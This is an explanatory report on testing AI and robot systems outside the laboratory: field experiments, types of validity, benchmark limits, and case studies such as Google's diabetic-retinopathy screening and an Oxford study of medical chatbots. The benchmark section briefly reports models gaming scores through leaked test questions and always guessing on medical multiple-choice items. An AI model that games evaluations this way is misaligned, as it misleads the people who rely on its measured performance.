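# Field experiments and in-situ prototyping for testing AI systems outside the laboratory

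## What counts as a field experiment

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a field experiment is a test of a system in a setting that was not built for the test, such as a hospital ward, a public road or a website with paying customers. The testers decide in advance what question to answer and what to measure. Engineers run field experiments because a machine that does well in a laboratory can do badly among people, weather and objects that its designers did not foresee. A related practice, in-situ prototyping, places an unfinished system in its intended setting so that its designers can learn what to change.

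That definition is stricter than common usage. Economists, computer scientists and software testers mean different things by experiments or tests "in the field".

### Where people test a machine

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its running example. The robot carries orders from the kitchen to the tables, and it must not hit anyone or go faster than 0.8 metres per second. Many current robots move using a policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements.

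In a simulation, the software drives a virtual robot through a virtual dining room. This is cheap, repeatable and safe, but friction, the way materials bend and sensor noise differ from their simulated versions. Roboticists call the resulting difference in performance the simulation-reality gap. A laboratory test uses the real robot in a space that the testers control. Chur and colleagues sketch one in which the robot drives repeatedly from a point labelled "kitchen" to a point labelled "table 3", past chairs and walking people, while observers record the success rate, travel time and collisions. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks and scoring, and it can be a simulation, a laboratory course or a file of images. A field test takes place in a working restaurant, an unstructured environment where the testers do not arrange the layout, the objects or the guests.

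Field tests are a small part of the literature. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classified under test environments, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world testing. Their "real-world" category can include laboratory tests with a real robot.

The main reason to leave the laboratory is distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it encounters in use. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (Corke, Dayoub and colleagues, 2020) gathered some early measurements for object-recognition programs. Accuracy fell by 10% to 14% on images from outside the benchmark, and performance fell by 40% when objects appeared from unusual viewpoints. Those figures describe networks from 2019 and earlier, so they don't show how large the gap is now, but its causes are more durable. People who take photographs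 for a dataset tend to centre the object and light it well, which a camera on a moving robot does not do. A real building also contains kinds of object that never appeared in training, which Corke and colleagues call open-set conditions. A robot's mistakes also affect what it sees next, because every image depends on where its earlier movements took the camera.

### Three kinds of validity

Whether a test took place in the field is separate from whether its result is valid. Researchers usually divide validity into internal, external and construct validity. The economist List (2026) defines these in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, and the definitions apply to AI systems with little change.

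Internal validity concerns whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Suppose a restaurant chain compares evenings with and without the robot to find out whether the robot shortens waiting times. List's account requires four conditions.

- The choice of robot evenings must have nothing to do with how busy those evenings would have been anyway. Random assignment secures this.
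- One evening's treatment must not affect another evening's result, and "with the robot" must mean the same thing each time.
- The robot must actually run on the evenings assigned to it.
- The chain must measure waiting times on every evening, including the ones that went badly.

If the manager puts the robot away whenever the room fills up, the third condition fails, and a simple comparison of the evenings when the robot ran will make it look better than it is.

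External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other places, people and times. In List's example, a retailer experiments on its Atlanta customers in 2026. Even a clean experiment gives the effect only for those customers in that period, so estimating the effect for Phoenix in 2030 takes further work. List regards internal and external validity as complements across a research programme, even where a single study has to trade one for the other. A sound study of one restaurant answers a narrow question more reliably than a sloppy study of forty restaurants answers a broad one.

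Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the ability or effect that researchers say it does. In object detection, the standard score, mean average precision, combines whether a program names objects correctly with whether it locates them correctly. Corke and colleagues show two detectors with scores of 37.4% and 39.0%, and the one with the higher score reported many objects that were not there. A robot that braked for nonexistent chairs would be useless in a restaurant, however good its score. List uses the term a little more narrowly, for whether the conditions of the theory under test hold in the study, including whether participants understand the situation as the researcher meant it. He cites professional bidders who avoid overpaying in the auctions they know but overpay in an unfamiliar laboratory format, which therefore did not measure their skill at their trade.

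### Five uses of the word in computing

In computing, "experiment" covers almost any activity in which someone runs a program to see what happens. In *Experiments in Computing*, Tedre and Moisseinen (2014) surveyed decades of argument over the word and found five common uses. They describe how computer scientists use the word without judging who is right. The five uses are easiest to tell apart by what remains unknown before the work starts.

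| Use | What nobody knows beforehand | With the restaurant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility experiment | Whether a machine can do the task at all | It carries one plate to one table |
| Trial experiment | How well the system performs on set measures, usually in a laboratory | Repeated runs across a mock dining room, with times and collisions |
| Field experiment | How well the system serves its purpose among the people and organisations that use it | Deliveries during an ordinary dinner service |
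| Comparison experiment | Whether system A beats system B on the same data and settings | Two navigation programs on the same route |
| Controlled experiment | Whether one factor causes a change in another | Two driving speeds, all else equal, to see whether speed causes spills |

These uses of "experiment" overlap. If a team compared two navigation programs during real dinner services and randomly chose which one ran each evening, the study would be a field experiment, a comparison experiment and a controlled experiment.

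A standard example of the field experiment in these debates is the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles across varied terrain. Tedre and Moisseinen note that the results of such tests are usually hard for other researchers to reproduce, because a live environment has many variables and little control. They still rank field experiments above case studies and surveys for control. Comparison experiments can be biased, even without dishonesty, when researchers choose a rival system, data and criteria that suit their own system. Tedre and Moisseinen also quote critics who consider feasibility experiments closer to existence proofs than to experiments.

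Researchers who study how people use devices define the term in their own way. In *Using Field Experiments to Evaluate Mobile Guides*, Goodman, Brewster and Gray (2004) reserve it for quantitative evaluations done in the field with real users. They were writing about handheld guides for pedestrians, and they note that light, weather, walking and the look of real landmarks can all change how well such a device works. They prefer field experiments to long observational studies for comparing devices, because observation alone rarely gives hard evidence for such comparisons. Their definition is close to the one at the head of this report, and it also shows that choosing to run a study in the field is separate from choosing to use quantitative measures.

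### The economists' classification

Economists experiment on people, so they classify experiments by the participants' situation. In *Field experiments*, Harrison and List (2004) proposed six factors that determine how closely an experiment matches field conditions: who the subjects are, what they already know, what goods are involved, the rules of the task, the stakes, and the surroundings. They also rejected the idea that a field experiment is a laboratory experiment with less control. An artificial task may produce tidy data but remove the circumstances that govern how people behave.

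This work led to a classification with four designs. List now separates them by whether the subjects come from the population of interest, whether the setting is natural, and whether the subjects know about the study.

| Design | People | Setting | Aware of the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whoever is convenient, typically students | Made by the researcher | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | From the population of interest | Made by the researcher | Yes |
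| Framed field experiment | From the population of interest | Natural | Yes |
| Natural field experiment | From the population of interest | Natural | No |

List puts the differences into an equation. Let τ be the average effect of a treatment, that is, the average difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. Let τ° be that effect for the population of interest, in its normal surroundings, when nobody knows of a study and nobody had to volunteer. The laboratory estimate then differs from τ° by a sum of four gaps:

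τ(lab) − τ° = Δ(people) + Δ(setting) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(volunteering)

An artefactual field experiment removes the first gap, a framed one removes the first two, and a natural one removes all four. People who do not know about a study cannot decline to join it, so removing awareness also removes the volunteering gap.

These gaps can be large. The dictator game is a laboratory exercise in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. List reports that 60 to 80 percent of subjects usually give something, and that the average gift is about 20 percent of the sum. When subjects did the same task with full anonymity and money they had earned, over 95 percent gave nothing.

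The natural field experiment has no gap in the equation because τ° is defined as what that design measures. The equation therefore shouldn't be read as ranking natural field experiments above other designs, and List's paper argues against that reading. The equation also assumes the four conditions of internal validity. Researchers can enforce all four in a laboratory, but in a natural field experiment they can enforce only random assignment. They can't stop workers from swapping shifts, customers from leaving letters unopened or people from dropping out of the data.

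The scheme needs some adapting for machines. A test of a robot in a working restaurant where all the guests have agreed to take part is a framed field experiment, and the guests may well step aside for the robot more politely than they otherwise would. If professional waiters try the robot in a mock dining room, the test is an artefactual field experiment. Economists count that as a kind of field experiment, but under this report's definition it is a laboratory test with well-chosen participants, because the testers built the room.

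### Field data without the field

Software engineers define a field test by where it runs. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), which covers robots that run on the widely used Robot Operating System, separates field testing from field-based testing. Field testing happens in the production environment, where the system does its job. Field-based testing is the wider term and includes in-house tests that only use data from the field, such as replaying last week's camera recordings on an office computer. Chur and colleagues introduce the term more narrowly, to mean operating a robot in the environment it was designed for. A system described as having undergone "field-based testing" may therefore not have been run in the field.

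Tests in the production environment can be online or offline. Online testing uses the copy of the system that is doing the job. It is more realistic than offline testing but raises questions of safety, privacy and security. Offline testing uses a separate copy in the same environment, which interferes less with the work and may cost less. In shadow mode, a form of offline testing, the system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.

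The distinction between a replay and a field experiment matters more for a robot than for most software. A recording contains only the consequences of the old program's decisions. Replaying it can show whether a new program would have recognised a chair, but not what the camera would have seen if the new program had turned left where the old one went straight on, or whether a waiter would have moved out of the way.

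### Explorative experiments

All of these schemes assume that researchers know what they are looking for, but in robotics they often do not. Amigoni and Schiaffonati's *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* examined 11 papers that won awards at two large robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. It found plenty of feasibility, trial and comparison experiments, but hardly anything that fully qualified as a controlled experiment. It also found work that did not fit any of the usual descriptions very well, in which teams adjusted settings to see what would happen or put a robot in situations it was not designed for. In one study, a person and a robot carried a table together, and the person paused halfway. In another, a robot that had learned to handle various foods had to handle tofu, which was not in its training.

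They propose the term "explorative experiment" for this kind of work. Such an experiment tests an artefact, something people built for a purpose, rather than a piece of nature. It aims to refine an intervention step by step and find its limits, whereas a classical experiment would test a general theory. The designers may also be the experimenters. The experimenters cannot control all the relevant factors from the start, and they gain part of that control only after the machine is in its environment.

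The last feature is the most unusual. Before starting a classical experiment, researchers list the factors that could matter and arrange to hold all but one constant. A team with a new restaurant robot cannot write that list in advance. If the robot stops in front of a mirrored wall, the team learns that reflections matter and can then cover the mirror, change the lighting or log every pass along that wall. Amigoni and Schiaffonati attribute the difficulty to the robot's many interacting parts, which make it hard to predict even for the people who built it, and to its surroundings, which include other people and are even harder to predict.

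Corke and colleagues criticize much the same habits. They observe that robotics journals and conferences demand experiments, yet the papers rarely state a hypothesis. Often the papers report only that "my robot worked", without the number of attempts, the reliability or the conditions. In computer vision, by contrast, a researcher can report that one algorithm beat another by a certain percentage on an agreed measure. Corke and colleagues advise roboticists to speak of evaluation instead of experiment, and to evaluate in simulation. No two runs of a real robot are alike, since slight noise in the first image alters the first movement, which alters the second image, and so on.

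Amigoni and Schiaffonati have the stronger argument about the missing hypothesis. Where no theory predicts how a machine will behave in a kitchen, a hypothesis written as a formality adds nothing, and it is sensible to use the robot to look for surprises. Simulation does not replace that search, because it varies only the factors its makers thought to include. They would not program a mirrored wall, for example, before learning that mirrors are a problem. Corke and colleagues sent a visual navigation program along the same simulated path at different times of day and with different camera positions and angles, and found that the conditions for poor performance were complex and far from obvious, which is a good argument for repeatable tests.

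The rest of the complaint stands, because a team needs no theory to count its attempts, report how many failed, or write down the lighting and the number of people in the room. If anything, exploration makes these duties heavier, because the people who built the robot also judge it. Amigoni and Schiaffonati partly concede the point. They note that most of the papers they examined only hint at the cycle of test and redesign, and describe only the final, successful tests in detail. They also acknowledge that explorative experiments are hard to repeat, that this could lead to over-optimistic readings, and that they have not yet dealt with the problem. Adjusting a robot until it copes with one restaurant teaches a team how to build the robot, but the team still needs fresh trials to find out how well it works.

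### A test of what qualifies

Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions for calling something a field experiment.

1. The testers state a question before the first trial. It need not be a hypothesis: "how often does the robot need help during dinner service?" will do.
2. They did not build the setting for the test. This excludes simulations, mock dining rooms and replays of recorded data.
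3. They define the measure. For the restaurant robot they would have to say what counts as a delivery, and what counts as an intervention, meaning any moment when a person helps, corrects or takes over.
4. They name a comparison or a threshold, such as the waiters' own performance, last year's robot, or 95 deliveries out of 100 without an intervention.
5. They keep a complete record of every trial, including the failed and abandoned ones, with the conditions at the time.

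Exploratory work can meet all five criteria if the team decides in advance what question it is asking and how it will measure success. Much of it will fail the first and fourth, which makes it in-situ prototyping. That work is worth doing to improve the design, but the team should not use the resulting success rate in marketing.

A demonstration video usually does not count as a field experiment, even if it was filmed in a real setting. It may prove that the robot can do the task, which makes it a feasibility experiment in Tedre and Moisseinen's sense. But if the video leaves out failed attempts, viewers cannot distinguish a robot that succeeded only on its fortieth attempt from one that never fails.

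A company pilot may or may not count as a field experiment. If a restaurant chain puts the robot in two branches for six weeks "to see how it goes", the pilot meets the condition on setting and perhaps no other. The same pilot would qualify if the chain wrote down its question, measure and threshold beforehand and logged every time staff rescued the robot. The log is the part to ask about, because an engineer who quietly frees the robot from chair legs can make a poor machine look good.

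An online A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, normally counts as a field experiment because it takes place in the working product and the comparison is part of its design. List classes such tests on live customers as natural field experiments and notes that firms like Google, Amazon and Netflix run thousands of them. The company still has to fix the question and the measure beforehand and account for users who left halfway. If it counts clicks and then claims that users found the answers more helpful, the test is still a field experiment, but it has poor construct validity because clicks are a poor measure of helpfulness.

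An ordinary product launch is not a field experiment, even though it has the most realistic setting and the most users, because nobody has set a question and there is nothing to compare the result with. A rise in sales after the launch could come from the robot, the season or the advertising. List observes that companies and governments change things for millions of people in this way every day without rigorous evaluation. The chain could fix this cheaply by delivering the robot to a randomly chosen half of its branches first and deciding beforehand what to measure in all of them. The first months of the launch would then be a field experiment.

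## When a benchmark is enough and when a field test is needed

A field experiment can take months and disrupts the people who work where it runs, while many benchmarks run overnight on a computer. A benchmark is enough for some decisions, depending on how close its score comes to measuring what the decision-maker needs to know.

### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark has n cases and a rule that scores each answer, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The headline figure is the average:

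score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If the benchmark's cases are a fair sample of a larger collection, the average score also estimates performance on that collection. It estimates performance in use only if users bring the same kinds of cases in the same proportions and the scoring rule reflects what they need. Performance in use can differ from the score in five ways.

Inputs in the field may differ from those in the benchmark. Google developed a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and declines to grade those of poor quality. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 4,537 patients. The program declined 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. About a third of the patients were over 60, which gives an overall rate of 20.9%.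 In a clinic where 80% of patients are over 60, the same program should decline about 0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 14.9% = 29%. This correction works only for characteristics that the testers recorded, so it would not help with a badly lit examination room.

People may also use the system in ways the benchmark does not cover. A benchmark question normally contains every fact needed to answer it, but users leave facts out, ask about something else or ignore the reply. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) calls this variation "user entropy" and criticizes most evaluation for treating it as noise. Chatbots add to the variation because they can give different replies to the same prompt.

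A fixed list of test cases leaves out how a system's outputs can change its later inputs. This happens with robots, but also in conversation, where a vague reply leads to a different follow-up question. It even happens with a program that only grades photographs. When Google's program rejected a picture, nurses sometimes retook or edited it, so the rejection changed what the program received next.

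Benchmark designers also simplify tasks so that a computer can grade them. They supply the necessary files, remove ambiguity and choose problems with a checkable answer. This leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants, which may be the hardest part of the job.

Finally, the grading may not measure what matters. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, runs automatic tests on AI-written software repairs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the software's maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a public-service chatbot that provides accurate information in a format that people with disabilities cannot use.

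### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Critics of benchmarks usually say that they flatter the system. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the error can go either way.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate ability because any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also one that a developer can imitate in training. Modern training by trial and error uses exercises much like benchmark problems, and some of the same software serves both purposes. Test questions also leak into training data, either word for word or in close paraphrase. A model can then score well without having the broader ability. Pursuing high scores can even make a product worse. A model that always guesses gains marks on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is a flaw in a system that advises doctors.

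Their argument that benchmarks understate ability concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), exceeds a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly made button. On a benchmark, each of these counts as a failure of ability. A person watching a single run could clear the obstacle and let the agent continue, but nobody can do that across hundreds of tasks. Budgets also limit what a benchmark can show. In one experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, at a cost of about $20,000, which is more than most benchmarks could spend on each task.

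There is also a difference between average and best performance. Suppose an agent completes a task in 10% of attempts. Its benchmark score on that task will be about 10%. If someone can afford 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The 10% figure is relevant to a company that wants the agent to do its accounts, because it will hand over each month's accounts once, while the 88% figure is relevant to an app store operator worried about automated spam, because spammers can keep trying. Concern about such spam is why Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store.

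The argument that benchmarks understate an agent's ability combines two complaints. If a CAPTCHA stops an agent, its score mismeasures the ability being tested. If an agent succeeds only occasionally, its low average is correct, but readers may mistake it for an upper limit on what the agent can do. Benchmarks can address the second problem by reporting success within k attempts (pass@k), as long as someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

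Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations" as a complement to benchmarks. An agent gets one long, realistic task, people may help it past incidental obstacles, and experts read the record of what it did. This is not quite the same as a field test, since the category includes the compiler project and a model playing a Pokémon game, both of which ran in closed computer environments. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

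### What benchmarks do better

Other researchers can repeat a benchmark because the cases and scoring stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. A field test is harder to repeat because the setting changes between tests. For example, an agent with internet access may do better next year only because someone has since published a solution.

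Benchmarks are also better than field tests for ranking systems. Suppose one agent succeeds at a long task 60% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time. If each tries once, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that only the better agent succeeds, a 16% chance that only the worse one does, and a 48% chance of a tie. A benchmark with several hundred tasks would easily separate them. Real settings can also yield rankings if many testers pool their trials, as in the robotics project RoboArena, but that takes far more organisation than running a script.

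Benchmarks also cost less to repeat than field tests. A hundred repetitions of the compiler experiment would cost about $2 million. Low cost matters most for products that change often. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a medical program may make it worse. The program's maker can test every new version on the same stored photographs before release, but cannot run a new clinical study each time.

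Repairing a benchmark is hard because many faults show up only when a stronger model finds a shortcut. Correcting them changes the test, so the testers must rerun all the older models or lose the ability to compare results over time. A benchmark that has stayed the same for years is therefore convenient for tracking progress but may contain known faults.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening program did well in the laboratory but ran into trouble in clinics. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the program was more than 90% accurate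 and could in principle answer in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the system. The developers had trained it on high-quality pictures and, to protect its accuracy, had set it to reject any picture below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures.

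If the program rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. The program also ran on remote computers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. But the program helped when conditions suited it. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

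The laboratory accuracy could still be correct. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Retina specialists checked every picture as a precaution, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

| | Program | Specialists checking the same pictures |
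|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The program missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms. But the study excluded patients whose eyes the clinics could not photograph, and it referred 31.5% of the rest to a specialist for signs of disease, unusable pictures or poor eyesight. It enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before Beede and colleagues' paper appeared. Google later held workshops in which nurses helped redesign the procedure, and the accuracy study cannot show whether those changes worked.

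Rejected pictures seem to have remained a problem in India. Brant and colleagues sampled patients seen there between 2019 and mid-2023 and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. Those figures cover only pictures that were good enough to grade and on which three human graders had agreed, which probably left out some of the hardest. The program could not grade 20.9% of the pictures, compared with 13.1% for the human graders, which left about 77 more patients per 1,000 without a grade. The developers set the threshold high so that the program would grade only clear pictures, but a clinic could in principle lower it and accept more errors.

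A better benchmark would have revealed some of the problems in Thailand. Google could have measured the rejection rate without installing anything, by collecting a few thousand unselected photographs from the clinics and counting rejections as well as errors. The upload times, the lost working days and the nurses' attempts to rescue pictures were much harder to foresee from photographs, because they arose from how the clinics worked.

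### Chatbots and medical decisions

Google's program dealt mostly with trained nurses, whereas chatbots deal directly with members of the public, who decide what to tell the system and what to do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford, tested how much this matters. In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK each read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

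The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no person involved.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
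| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in their choice of action. A developer who looked only at the models' own answers would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with participants. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation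 on average, about a third of them correct, and participants did little better than that when picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing examinations. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the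 real people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones, which suggests that simulation may not be an adequate substitute for recruiting people.

The study comes closest to what economists call an artefactual field experiment, with suitable people in a setting that the researchers made. It was not a field trial, because nobody was ill, the researchers wrote the symptoms, and a wrong answer had no consequences. A person in real pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a written case, or might panic and leave out more. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions, so the percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. The method would still transfer well, because it needs no hospital, puts no patient at risk, and detects a failure that neither the examination questions nor the simulated patients predicted.

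### Forms between the benchmark and the field

The Oxford study tested real people, but in an artificial situation. Several recent programmes try to organise such tests so that each covers what another leaves out.

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators check what a system can do. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life. Together, the levels can show whether a fault that took an expert an hour to provoke also occurs in normal use. A fault that occurs every day deserves more attention than one that only experts can find, unless the damage from the expert-only fault would be severe.

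FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, is a project based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters describe a plan in which large panels of remote participants would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they gave up or switched tools. An automated script would run the same tasks without people, as in the part of the Oxford study where the models worked alone. People and a language model would score both sets of results against the same criteria, and the gap between them would show how much depends on the users. In one of their examples, transport companies use the comparison to decide which steps in routing and customer notices can run without a dispatcher's review. A "metrics hub" would publish indicators such as how often people had to redo the system's work.

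Under this report's definition, FRAME's evaluation is a large controlled study with realistic tasks, although its planners call it "in situ". The panel works through assigned tasks in a sandbox, not in a setting that existed before the test. The study can show that users of a tool redo a lot of its work, but not whether a particular office would change its staffing as a result.

The related CIRCLE framework, which Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, presented at a 2026 conference, deals with the order of the work. Its six stages take their names from the letters:

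1. Contextualize: ask the people affected what worries them. In the running example, a school fears that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot.
2. Identify: turn the worry into something observable, and choose the methods and participants.
3. Represent: run the trials, with automated tests alongside them if useful.
4. Compare: analyse what happened, for instance how often teachers checked a quiz that the chatbot had written against the required learning outcomes.
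5. Learn: discuss the findings with the people who must act on them.
6. Extend: keep monitoring after the decision, and revise the questions as use changes.

CIRCLE is useful because it starts with the decision-makers' concern and then looks for a measure that fits it, whereas benchmark users often start with an available dataset and ask later what its score means for them. Schwartz and colleagues admit that this approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be more than a single team can do. The school example is an illustration, not a trial, and the FRAME paper likewise describes a design without reporting results. Neither CIRCLE nor FRAME has yet shown that its evidence leads to better decisions than a careful pilot would.

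### Choosing a test

The choice should begin with the decision that the result will inform. The table gives a starting point for common decisions.

| Decision | Usually enough | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models to build on | A benchmark close to the intended task | The scores are close, or users may handle the models differently |
| Whether to release an update | The previous benchmark plus stored data from real use | The update changes what users see or when the system declines to answer |
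| Whether a capability exists at all | A few attempts with a generous budget and recorded help | The main obstacles lie in live services or institutions |
| Whether the public can use a system | People working through set scenarios | Illness, money or time pressure may change how they behave |
| Whether to install a system in a clinic or restaurant | A field test there | Later sites differ in equipment, staff or users |

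The next step is to list what is already known about the five gaps: inputs, users, feedback, tidied tasks and grading. If there is evidence on each from a similar place, a benchmark may be enough even for an installation. A high score alone leaves all five gaps open. Many of them can be narrowed with less work than a field test. Unselected photographs from the clinics would cover much of the gap in inputs, and having a few dozen people try the system with written scenarios would expose many problems with users.

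The cost of error then decides how much testing is worth paying for. Let p be the probability that a field test would reveal a problem and change the decision, L the loss that the change would avoid, and C the cost of the test. On financial grounds alone, the test is worth running when

p × L > C

Suppose a restaurant chain would lose $400,000 by installing robots in 40 branches and then removing them, and a trial in two branches costs $30,000. The trial pays for itself if it has more than a 7.5% chance (30,000 / 400,000) of preventing this mistake. If the chain has tested the robot only in a mock dining room, it would be unwise to assume a lower chance. Now suppose the robot has worked for a year in 30 branches. If a failure in the next branch would cost $10,000 and a trial has a 1% chance of finding one, the trial is worth at most $100, so the chain should install the robot and keep a log.

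The value of p is a guess, and the formula assumes the trial is long enough to detect the problem. The formula also leaves out injuries, which a company should not simply trade against the price of a trial. Where a mistake could hurt someone, the benchmark and scenario tests should come first, because they can expose dangerous faults before the system reaches any patient or customer. The field test should then include a safeguard, like the specialists who checked every picture in the Thai accuracy study. If no adequate safeguard is possible, a high benchmark score does not justify installing the system without a field test.

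## Putting a prototype into its real setting

Engineers use in-situ prototyping to improve a design, so they should change a robot as soon as they understand why it failed. They have to leave the robot alone during a formal trial, which estimates how well a fixed design performs, or the results will combine data from different versions of it.

Suppose a restaurant robot completes 18 of 40 deliveries. After engineers replace its wheels, it completes 24 of 40, and after they rewrite its route planner, it completes 36 of 40. The overall rate is 65%, which does not match the rate of any of the three versions. The last version's 90% is closer to what the current robot can do, but luck may have raised that figure, because the engineers stopped making changes when it looked good.

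Prototyping usually begins with cheap steps that put nobody at risk and ends with steps in which the system acts.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the site without the system | Routines, obstacles and unwritten rules | How people will react to the machine | Further visits no longer change the description of the task |
| Wizard of Oz test: a hidden person does some or all of the machine's work | How people respond, and which actions the machine needs | Whether software could do the operator's part | Operators can write down the rules they follow |
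| Shadow mode: live inputs, unused outputs | Accuracy on live data, missing inputs, delays, number of alerts | What people would do with the outputs | Errors and alerts stay within limits set beforehand |
| Supervised partial operation | Mechanical faults, and how much correction the work needs | Performance without the supervisor | Supervisors rarely step in, and the team understands why when they do |
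| Revise and repeat | Whether a repair works, and what else it breaks | Performance at other sites | The latest changes make little difference |

The team then freezes the version, making no further changes, and the formal trial can begin. Few projects need every step. A hidden operator is of little use in testing a program that reads X-rays, and a team can't learn much from running a robot gripper in shadow mode because the gripper has to touch things.

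### Watching the site

Dehydration is common among people in care homes, so a robot that brings drinks could be useful there. In *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues tested such robots in a Danish care home, a German care home, a university canteen and a concert hall lobby. In the Danish home, they watched staff at work, interviewed groups and held design workshops, and found that almost every resident received a special drink in a special container, which a robot with a tray of identical glasses cannot provide. The German home allowed more general service, but somebody still had to keep sugary juice away from residents with diabetes.

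Some important facts about a site concern its customers. A University of Cambridge team built Vegebot, a robot that harvests iceberg lettuce, and trained its vision program to treat a head about 18 cm across as ready to pick. Birrell, Hughes and colleagues (2019) report in *A field‐tested robotic harvesting system for iceberg lettuce* that the harvesting specification changed on the day of one field test, and workers also picked lettuces they would normally have left as immature. This made many of the program's answers wrong, although the plants were the same. The team could have learned from the growers that "ready to pick" depends on the market, and then made the size an adjustable setting.

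### Two robot rubbish bins in New York

In the summers of 2022 and 2023, a team led from Cornell University placed two rubbish barrels with motorised wheels in public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 hours of Wizard of Oz testing, in which two hidden researchers steered the barrels with small gamepads. Another researcher interviewed people who had encountered the barrels and asked for their consent afterwards.

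The paper is mainly a practical guide, and it describes how the public behaved without giving counts. Plaza users assumed that the barrels drove themselves, and bystanders sometimes chatted with the operators about the robots without knowing who was driving. Some people approached the barrels directly, but the researchers warn that people who dislike a robot may quietly avoid it. They advise interviewing everyone who reacts in any way, because surveying only the people who walk up to a robot would make it look more popular than it is.

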